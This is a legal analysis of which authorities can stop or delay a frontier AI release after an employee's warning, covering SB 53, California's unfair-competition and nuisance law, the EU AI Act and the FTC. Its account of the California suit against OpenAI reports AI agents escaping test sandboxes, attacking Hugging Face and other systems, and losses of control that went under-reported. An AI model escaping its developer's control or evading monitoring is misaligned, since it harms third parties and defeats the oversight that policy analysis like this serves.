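# Legal powers to halt or delay a frontier AI deployment after an insider report

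## From an insider's report to an order to stop: the steps and the kinds of order

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that developers can build. Companies test these models before release, and much of what the tests show stays with the staff who ran them. An insider report is information that a current or former employee or contractor gives a public authority about a danger or a breach of law inside the company. Whether the authority can then stop or delay the model depends on the law it works under, which differs between the California Attorney General, the European Commission's AI Office and the US federal agencies.

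Enforcement against frontier developers is new. California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A similar inquiry began in Europe in October (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By early December, the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations within the month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Both matters concern attacks on outside companies that had already happened. An insider's warning may come before any harm, which makes it more useful but also harder to act on.

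### From the report to the proof

An insider report can't delay a model's release unless someone with legal power over the developer uses that power. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 frontier-model law by the legal research institute LawAI, describes gaps in that power. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that collects incident reports, lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The analysis predates the suit against OpenAI, but the suit is consistent with it, because the state had to plead breaches of law and could not rely on danger alone.

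The first step is for an authority to receive and read the report, though reading it is sometimes optional. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from members of the public. The law gives special protection to employees who warn the Attorney General or a federal authority of a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require either to investigate. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly account of the employee reports that the Attorney General's office has reviewed, though the office may review few reports and act on none of them.

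The authority then has to connect the warning to a legal duty that the company has broken or is about to break. If no law forbids the release of a model that can plan a cyberattack, a government lawyer has no legal claim to bring, even with proof that the model can do so. The connection is easiest to make when the law requires the developer to keep its own promises. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to comply with its published safety framework, which explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. An employee who reports that managers ignored the framework is therefore also reporting a breach of law.

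Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request safeguards even if the developer has not breached the Act. The Commission must first have evaluated the model, and the evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", which in the Act means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

Proof takes longest. One employee's account is an allegation, and the company holds most of the records that could confirm or refute it. Authorities therefore depend on compulsory information requests, such as subpoenas, which the company is legally bound to answer. California's case against OpenAI gives an idea of the pace:

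- In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.
- In August the Attorney General announced a formal investigation.
- In late September he served an investigative subpoena, which he announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).
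- In mid-November he sued.

In the meantime, the company handed over what the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls "a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. The state sued without the full record. It had other material, including what it describes as OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it made the company's thin answers part of its case. So a company that answers slowly can delay an authority without necessarily blocking it.

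The Commission can also test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* covers requests for access up to and including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. These procedural rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). Commission staff, or experts working for them, could in principle rerun the test that an insider describes, which matters a good deal when the insider has no documents.

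### Agencies that can order, and agencies that have to ask

Once an authority has proof, it either issues an order itself or asks a judge for one. California's Attorney General has to ask a judge, so filing his complaint against OpenAI put the company under no new obligation to change anything. The Commission can issue an order itself. In urgent cases, the procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound before a full inquiry.

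The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can take either route. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) describes an internal procedure that resembles a trial. The agency issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. An administrative law judge hears the case and recommends dismissal or a cease-and-desist order. Either side can appeal to the full commission, whose order generally becomes binding 60 days after service unless the commission or a court suspends it. The company can challenge the order in a federal court of appeals. If it disobeys a final order, it owes a civil penalty for each violation, which a federal district court must assess.

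An agency that can issue its own orders is therefore not always faster. To stop conduct at once, the FTC asks a district court for an injunction that lasts while the agency's internal case runs. It may do so when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the FTC enforces. The words "about to violate" matter for an insider report because the breach may still be a few days away.

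An authority that needs a court order must persuade a judge before it can halt or delay the deployment. If an agency can issue a binding order itself, the company must obey or go to court, and the model may stay off the market while the judges consider the case. A company can comply with or appeal an order from either source, but if it appeals, it must still obey the order in the meantime unless the appeal suspends it.

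### Where an authority is free to do nothing

An official may decline to go on at almost every one of these steps. US law strongly protects that choice for federal agencies. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection, a use the agency had never approved. The agency refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges presumptively may not review a federal agency's decision not to enforce, partly because that decision requires balancing many factors that the agency understands better than a court does.

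According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion*, a challenger can rebut the presumption where Congress has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The prisoners pointed to the drug law's ban on misbranded and unapproved drugs, and to the agency's own policy statement that it was "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses, but neither was enough. An insider who wanted to force a federal agency to move against a model would need a statute specifying when the agency should act. The company is better placed, since a court can at least check whether an agency that does act has exceeded its powers.

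*Heckler* does not govern California or the EU, but the wording of their laws leaves officials similar discretion not to act. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so nobody else can bring that claim if he declines. The European Commission "may" open proceedings and "may" request measures. Its staff treat technical compliance dialogues with developers as what the Commission calls "a first tool of choice", and may use formal powers if those talks are not sufficient. A company that builds on someone else's model and lodges a complaint has the right to give its views before the Commission closes any resulting proceedings, but the procedural rules give no such right to an employee who sends a warning.

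### The kinds of order, ranked by what they do to the model

| Order | Effect on the model | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent injunction | Whatever the judge forbids or requires, up to a complete stop | Indefinite, after a final judgment |
| Preliminary injunction | The same range | While the court decides the case |
| Emergency court order | The same range, usually just enough to keep things as they are | Days or weeks, until a fuller hearing |
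| Recall | Users lose the model; the supplier takes it back or disables it | Until the authority is satisfied |
| Withdrawal | Supply stops; existing users may keep what they have | Until the authority is satisfied |
| Restriction | Supply continues, but to fewer users, in fewer places or for fewer purposes | As ordered |
| Mandated mitigation | The model stays available with added safeguards | As ordered |
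| Civil penalty | None; the company pays the state | Imposed after the breach |

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The three court orders at the top of the table differ in timing and in how much proof the judge needs, but they can contain nearly the same terms. Their rank therefore reflects only the most a judge could order. An injunction that only requires better monitoring restricts a model less than a recall does. California is also asking for abatement, a court order to remove the cause of a public nuisance. Such an order can also range from a repair to a shutdown.

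The distinction between withdrawal and recall comes from product law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers, the people or organisations using it, already have. Both definitions are written for AI *systems*, the products built around a model, but the power in Article 93 is to request the withdrawal or recall of a *model*. How fully a developer can carry out a recall depends largely on how it supplies the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch off access. If it has published the weights for download, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

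Civil penalties come last because they don't themselves stop a deployment, though the prospect of a large enough penalty can still influence the decision to deploy. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

### The stages of a model's life

A model usually passes through five stages: training, testing, internal use, limited release to selected customers, and general release to everyone. The stages overlap. Developers often test a model while still training it, and staff may start using it early to write code or do research. A company can keep a model in internal use for as long as it likes.

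Most of the duties in SB 53 apply late in this sequence. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a law centred on deployment. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began. SB 53 did not bring those provisions back. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. This includes a limited release to paying customers, but not giving the model to others, such as outside testers, mainly for development or evaluation. The safety framework must still cover risks from internal use.

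The corresponding event in the AI Act is placing on the market, which means the first time a provider makes a model available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. A release to a handful of European customers can be enough. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The marked-up text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change that wording. Some duties start earlier: a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. How far the Act applies to a model that never reaches the market is disputed.

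Older, more general laws are not tied to these stages. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", and California's suit concerns models that were still in testing. These laws reach further but are less precise, since none of them specifies a test result or threshold at which a model has to stop.

### A test case

Suppose a large frontier developer based in California also sells its models in the EU, and its newest model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the stopping threshold in its published framework, if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, the company will not release it or use it extensively in-house until new safeguards have passed review. Ten days before the planned release, an employee on the safety team reports to the authorities that the model crossed the threshold in a test and that management overruled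 the result. The employee can describe the test but has taken no documents. No one has been harmed yet.

Only a very fast court order or an interim measure could arrive in the ten days before the release. California took about four months after the attack on Hugging Face to file a complaint, and any order would come later. The FTC's internal order would not bind the company until 60 days after a trial and a decision. The European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. Even a fast court order or interim measure would have to rest largely on the employee's word and whatever the company chose to hand over in the first week.

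In version B, the company will not release the model. The model already does the company's research, writing code and running experiments that go into the next model. An authority would have no launch to block, no customers to cut off and no deadline. But if the employee is right, the use that the framework was supposed to prevent is already under way.

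## What SB 53 lets the California Attorney General do

SB 53 is the employee's most obvious recourse in the test case. The Attorney General can use it to make a large company pay a penalty for breaking its own published promises, but not to keep a model off the market.

### The duties a developer can breach

The text that the California Legislature enacted contains four main duties that an insider might see a company breach.

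| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at the moment of deployment |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers; large ones must also be truthful about whether they follow their framework | Continuously |
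| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

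The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still, because most of it requires harm that has already happened. Either someone was hurt because outsiders accessed the model's weights or the developer lost control of the model, or a catastrophic risk materialized and caused harm. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer that discovers its model can carry out a serious cyberattack therefore has no incident to report. Even a real attack on another company may not count if nobody is hurt, the damage stays below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer.

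An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made a model's first crossing of one of the developer's own danger thresholds a reportable incident. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to this in July 2025, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. The enacted law has no such clause.

None of the four duties forbids a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A company could satisfy its duty to disclose by publishing a transparency report that accurately describes a catastrophic risk, then release the model the same day. The release itself could breach SB 53 only if it violated the company's duty to comply with its own framework.

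### Why the framework's wording decides the case

A large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not specify where to set a threshold or what must happen when a model crosses it. The July draft would have required a developer to publish the actions it would take at each threshold, its reasons for each decision to deploy, and whether it could promptly shut down the copies of a model under its control. The Legislature dropped all three requirements.

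Suppose an employee reports that a model crossed the company's cyberattack threshold and managers released it anyway. Whether the release broke the law depends on the company's framework. If the framework bars release until new safeguards have passed review, the company has broken the law. If it requires only a review, the company complies by holding one, whatever the reviewers conclude. If it lets the chief executive approve a release whose benefits seem to outweigh its risks, that approval may be enough to comply.

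A developer can also change its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law sets no standard for the justification. It is unclear whether a company could loosen a threshold, release the model the next day and publish the change three weeks later. A judge might well hold that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, since the law requires the company to publish its framework as well as follow it.

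Supporters thought this flexibility was a strength. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, backed the bill in a letter included in *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the vetoed SB 1047, and warned that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to scale back their safety programmes. That argument has some force, since a voluntary promise is harder to abandon quietly once it becomes enforceable. But it depends on companies having made strong promises, and SB 53 gives cautious lawyers a reason to write weaker ones.

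### A civil penalty, but no injunction

If a large frontier developer breaches one of these duties, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. The penalty can be up to $1 million, depending on how severe the violation is.

SB 53's penalty clause does not apply to smaller companies. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $400 million must still publish a basic transparency report, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and report incidents, but it faces no penalty under SB 53 if it fails to. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups criticised the focus on company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build models with similar capabilities.

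SB 53 does not let the Attorney General seek an injunction against a developer that breaches these duties, so he cannot use it to ask a court to delay a release, restrict access to a model or require extra safeguards. SB 1047 would have let him seek one. SB 53 also gives him no power to demand documents. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so he can still seek an injunction under an older statute such as the Unfair Competition Law, as he has done against OpenAI. He can also use his office's general subpoena powers, as he did in the OpenAI inquiry.

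The penalty is small for companies of this size. For a developer right at the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. Every company that the penalty clause covers earns more than $500 million, so the true share is always lower. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, or less than an hour of sales. Penalties for several violations would add up, and five at the maximum would cost a company at the $500 million threshold 1% of its annual revenue. But the law does not explain how to count violations. A release that ignores the company's framework might be one violation, or one for each promise the company broke.

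The September analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million, among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The July analysis shows that the higher figure had always been reserved for repeat offenders:

| Violation in the July 2025 draft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation |
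| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing but with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing and with such a risk, first time | $1 million |
| Knowing and with such a risk, each later time | $10 million |

The Legislature kept the $1 million ceiling for a company that knowingly creates a serious danger for the first time, but removed the tenfold increase for doing it again, which matters for developers that release several models a year. It also raised the ceiling for minor breaches. The business groups objected that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, but the final law includes no such period.

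According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Senate approved an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0 in May. The Assembly passed the narrower bill by 45 to 7 on 12 September, a week after these amendments.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would normally qualify, but a software engineer who happens to see an alarming test result may not. The definition does not mention former employees. Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower statute to report a breach of SB 53, but that statute protects reports of lawbreaking, so it is less help to someone who has seen a danger that breaks no law.

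SB 53 protects a covered employee's report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. For the danger ground, the July draft required only a belief that the activities posed a catastrophic risk. The business groups complained that even the final wording was too subjective for research, where specialists often disagree about what is risky. The danger ground is important to insiders because it protects a warning about a model that the company's framework would allow it to release.

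The employee may take the information to:

- the Attorney General, including through his existing whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

This list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, journalists or the European Commission. The company may not retaliate against an employee for a disclosure to a recipient on the list, or use a contract or policy, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent one.

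Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can make reports anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

Contractors lost their protection during the bill's passage. The July draft covered independent contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members if they worked on catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the concessions to opponents and gives no more specific reason. It notes that, as a result, these clauses do not protect outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). This gap is serious because a developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and they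 may be the first to see a dangerous result.

### The injunction that a whistleblower can win

SB 53 provides for one kind of injunction, which protects employees who suffer retaliation. They can ask a state court for temporary or preliminary relief. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the whistleblower clauses, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

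If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Such a case concerns only retaliation and attempts to silence the employee. A judge could stop the company from dismissing the employee or enforcing a gagging clause, but would not be deciding whether the company could release the model. The launch could therefore go ahead even if the employee won the order and returned to work.

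### What officials must do with a report

The Attorney General must refer calls to the whistleblower hotline to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 does not require him to investigate, sets no deadline, and gives the employee no right to a reply. The requirements for the company's own internal channel are stricter in that respect.

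The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. He must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out that a warning exists.

The first public sign of an employee's report may be the Attorney General's anonymised yearly summary, which starts in 2027 and goes to the Legislature and the governor. The Office of Emergency Services sends them a similar summary of critical safety incidents. Because both summaries present information only in combined form, a reader might learn that the Attorney General's office reviewed a dozen employee reports but not which companies they concerned.

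The final law gives the Attorney General less information than earlier drafts did. The bill's successive versions, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), show that incident reports would originally have gone straight to him, but the Legislature redirected them to the Office of Emergency Services, which can choose whether to forward them. The Legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits. Starting in 2030, auditors would have checked whether each large developer had followed its safety protocol and sent the Attorney General a summary. Without those audits, he depends more on employees to tell him that a company has ignored its framework.

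The Attorney General also needs staff to read the material he receives. The state's Department of Justice, which he heads, expected to need eight people and about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. That amount equals two maximum penalties under the law. The department said it could not carry out the bill without new money, and the bill provided none. The final law may cost the department somewhat less, because the estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task the final law does not give it.

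### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 and broken its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

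No public action seems to have sought SB 53's own penalty since then. The November suit against OpenAI relies on the state's ban on unfair and unlawful business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites that law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Some of the allegations still concern matters that SB 53 also addresses. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing to follow its own internal policies.

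SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposing a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

### The test case under SB 53

The employee in the test case works on the safety team and would probably count as a covered employee, but deciding what to report is harder. The launch is still ten days away, so the company may not have broken its framework yet. Overruling the test result could already be a breach if managers skipped a review procedure set out in the framework. Otherwise the employee has to base the report on the danger the model poses. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the employee must reasonably believe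 that the attack could reach the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A "serious cyberattack" under the company's framework might fall well below those thresholds.

During the ten days before launch, the Attorney General can question the company and warn that he may sue. He cannot seek a penalty unless managers have already violated the framework, because the penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply". The clause does not give him the FTC's power to act when a company is about to violate the law. The dropped clause on danger thresholds would not have helped much either, since it would have given a developer 15 days to report crossing one.

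Once the company releases the model, the Attorney General could have as many as three claims. First, the company has failed to comply with its framework. Second, if its transparency report leaves out the assessment that triggered the threshold, the report may not meet the law's requirements. Third, if the company claims to have followed the framework, it may have made a false statement. If each claim involves one violation, the maximum total penalty is $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold.

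The company would probably reply that its managers honestly thought the test was flawed. That could defeat the claim about false statements, because the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exemption for breaking the framework, so that claim would depend on whether the framework lets managers overrule a test. The model could stay on sale while the court decided, and a judgment for the state under SB 53 would not take it off the market.

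In version B, the company keeps the model in-house and never deploys it, so it owes no transparency report. But it has already begun the extensive in-house use that its framework rules out, so the Attorney General could sue as soon as he had proof. He could recover a penalty of up to $1 million for that violation, but he would need another law to make the company stop using the model.

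## Court orders California can seek under older laws

Two older California laws provide for an injunction against a dangerous release, which SB 53 does not. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets a judge order a company to end a danger to the community. Attorney General Rob Bonta is using both against OpenAI. He also signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 under which one of the company's committees can halt a release.

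### The Unfair Competition Law

The law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Each adjective is a separate ground, so the state needs to prove only one.

| Ground | What the state must show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | The practice breaks another law | Releasing a model in breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow |
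| Unfair | The practice does the public more harm than its benefits justify, or offends a policy found in another law; courts disagree about the test | Testing a model's hacking skills without isolating it properly |
| Fraudulent | The practice is likely to deceive members of the public | Promising constant monitoring that doesn't happen |

A judge can issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in such a practice. Because this covers anyone who "proposes" to engage in one, the Attorney General can act on an insider's warning before the release, much as the FTC can when a company is "about to violate" a law. He needs evidence that the practice will probably continue or begin, because an injunction prevents future conduct rather than punishing past conduct. He doesn't have to show that anyone lost money or believed a false statement.

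The violation the state proves also limits the order it can get. If a company's only offence was to claim that it monitored its tests constantly, it could obey an injunction by withdrawing the claim and keep testing without constant monitoring. To change how a company tests or releases a model, the state has to show that the testing or release is itself unlawful or unfair.

### Whether the law can borrow SB 53

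In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that the "unlawful" ground makes violations of other laws actionable in their own right. A plaintiff can rely on almost any federal, state or local law, including one that does not itself provide for injunctions. If SB 53 is one of those laws, the Attorney General could ask for an injunction against a developer that is about to ignore its framework.

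A developer would object that the Legislature deliberately left injunctions out of SB 53. The vetoed SB 1047 included them, so SB 53's capped penalty looks like part of the compromise. *Cel-Tech* gives this objection some support, because the court held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to get around the Legislature's decision that some conduct is lawful or that nobody may sue over it.

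The Attorney General probably has the better argument. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, so the Legislature did not approve of ignoring it. The Unfair Competition Law adds its remedies to those of other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. When the Legislature wanted to limit such claims in the state's consumer privacy act, it barred private plaintiffs from basing a claim under another law on the act's provisions. SB 53 has no similar clause. The privacy act's bar does not apply to the state, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) against the streaming company Sling TV cites both the privacy act and the Unfair Competition Law in its caption. Still, no court appears to have decided whether a plaintiff can base an Unfair Competition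 Law claim on a violation of SB 53.

Suing over SB 53 violations under the Unfair Competition Law would help most against smaller developers, which SB 53's penalty clause does not cover. They could then face both a penalty and an injunction.

However, the state can borrow a duty only as the Legislature wrote it. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the law's exclusion of the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. If OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, the state has no violation to borrow. The same is true if a developer's framework permits a release.

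### Public nuisance

A public nuisance claim does not require a breach of another statute, so it can be useful to an insider who has seen a real danger at a company that followed its framework.

Under section 3479 of the Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. Section 3494 lets an authorised public body or officer abate a public nuisance. The California Supreme Court added in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

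California courts have applied public nuisance law to commercial products. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay for removing the hazard. An insider report could similarly show what managers knew, for example by revealing a failed safety test and an email overruling it. But the lead paint litigation lasted nearly two decades, and it concerned injuries that doctors had documented for much longer. A judge can also restrain a nuisance that has not yet happened, but the state must show that the harm is likely, and for a new model its only evidence may be a test result.

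### How quickly a judge can act

A full trial takes years, so a dispute over a planned release would depend on the preliminary injunction. The test for a public authority comes from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county wanted to stop a waste company from accepting hazardous materials that, in the county's view, its land-use permit did not cover. The California Supreme Court set out these steps:

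1. The authority shows that it will probably win at trial, under a law that specifically provides for an injunction.
2. The judge then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If it does, the judge compares the actual harm on each side and also considers how strong the case is.

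The presumption is a large advantage, because an ordinary plaintiff must prove that it will suffer more from waiting than the defendant would from the order. The court reasoned that lawmakers who provide for an injunction have already decided a violation harms the public. A developer could argue that this reasoning does not apply to a claim borrowed from SB 53, because SB 53 does not provide for an injunction. The state would reply that it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which does.

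In an emergency, the state can notify a company by ten in the morning and appear before a judge the next day to ask for a temporary restraining order. If the judge grants one without the usual notice, the court must hold a hearing on the preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. An ordinary motion for a preliminary injunction requires 16 court days' notice, a little over three weeks. The state does not have to post a bond to cover the company's losses.

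A case against Uber and Lyft shows how these rules apply to large technology companies. In May 2020 the Attorney General and three city attorneys sued under the Unfair Competition Law and a new employment law, accusing the companies of wrongly treating drivers as independent contractors. They asked for a preliminary injunction in late June, and a San Francisco judge granted it on 10 August. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, but upheld it in October. Voters changed the underlying law in November, before the companies had to comply.

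The wording of an order can determine whether an appeal suspends it. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires a party to change the existing situation, but not one that only forbids it to act. If the state gets an order before a launch, the company must hold the model back while it appeals. If the model is already out, the company can argue that a recall order changes the existing situation and is therefore suspended during the appeal. The state would answer that an order to stop supplying the model only forbids further violations. That argument would be weaker for an order to retrieve copies from customers.

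A company that intentionally disobeys an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing conduct counts separately. A year of defiance could therefore cost as little as

365 × $6,000 = $2.19 million.

A large developer could afford that, but few executives would risk jail for an earlier launch. A judge can also hold the company and its managers in contempt, which can mean up to five days in jail for each act, or longer for someone who can obey the order but refuses.

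### People v. OpenAI

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The lead incident is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets.

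The state mainly objects to how OpenAI tests its models before release. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control, then for several weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state also describes intrusions into code databases, public information websites, foreign government health records and OpenAI's own systems.

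KQED reported that OpenAI said it had switched off safety filters to measure accurately how well the models could hack. Testers would learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses every request to hack, so a sensible injunction would probably allow such tests and regulate how the models are isolated and monitored during them.

The allegation of deception draws on OpenAI's own figures. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. That gap alone doesn't prove deception. The state would still have to show that what OpenAI told the public was likely to mislead people, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

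The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from Headwaters Wire. If true, that could also breach SB 53. The complaint's caption doesn't mention SB 53, and both Xinhua and Headwaters Wire describe only unfair competition and nuisance claims, which suggests that the state is not seeking SB 53's own penalty. The state could still be trying to borrow SB 53, because a plaintiff can cite a borrowed statute in the body of a complaint without naming it in the caption.

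#### The subpoena and the employees' warning

The state says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with Bonta's September subpoena. When a company resists such a subpoena, the Attorney General has to ask a court to enforce it. By suing, Bonta gained the ordinary tools of civil litigation, including demands for documents and questioning of witnesses under oath.

He needs those records partly because the main outside investigation was narrow. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days of activity, Mission Local reported, although OpenAI had detected irregularities earlier. At OpenAI's request, the groups agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, and the state's case depends largely on that question.

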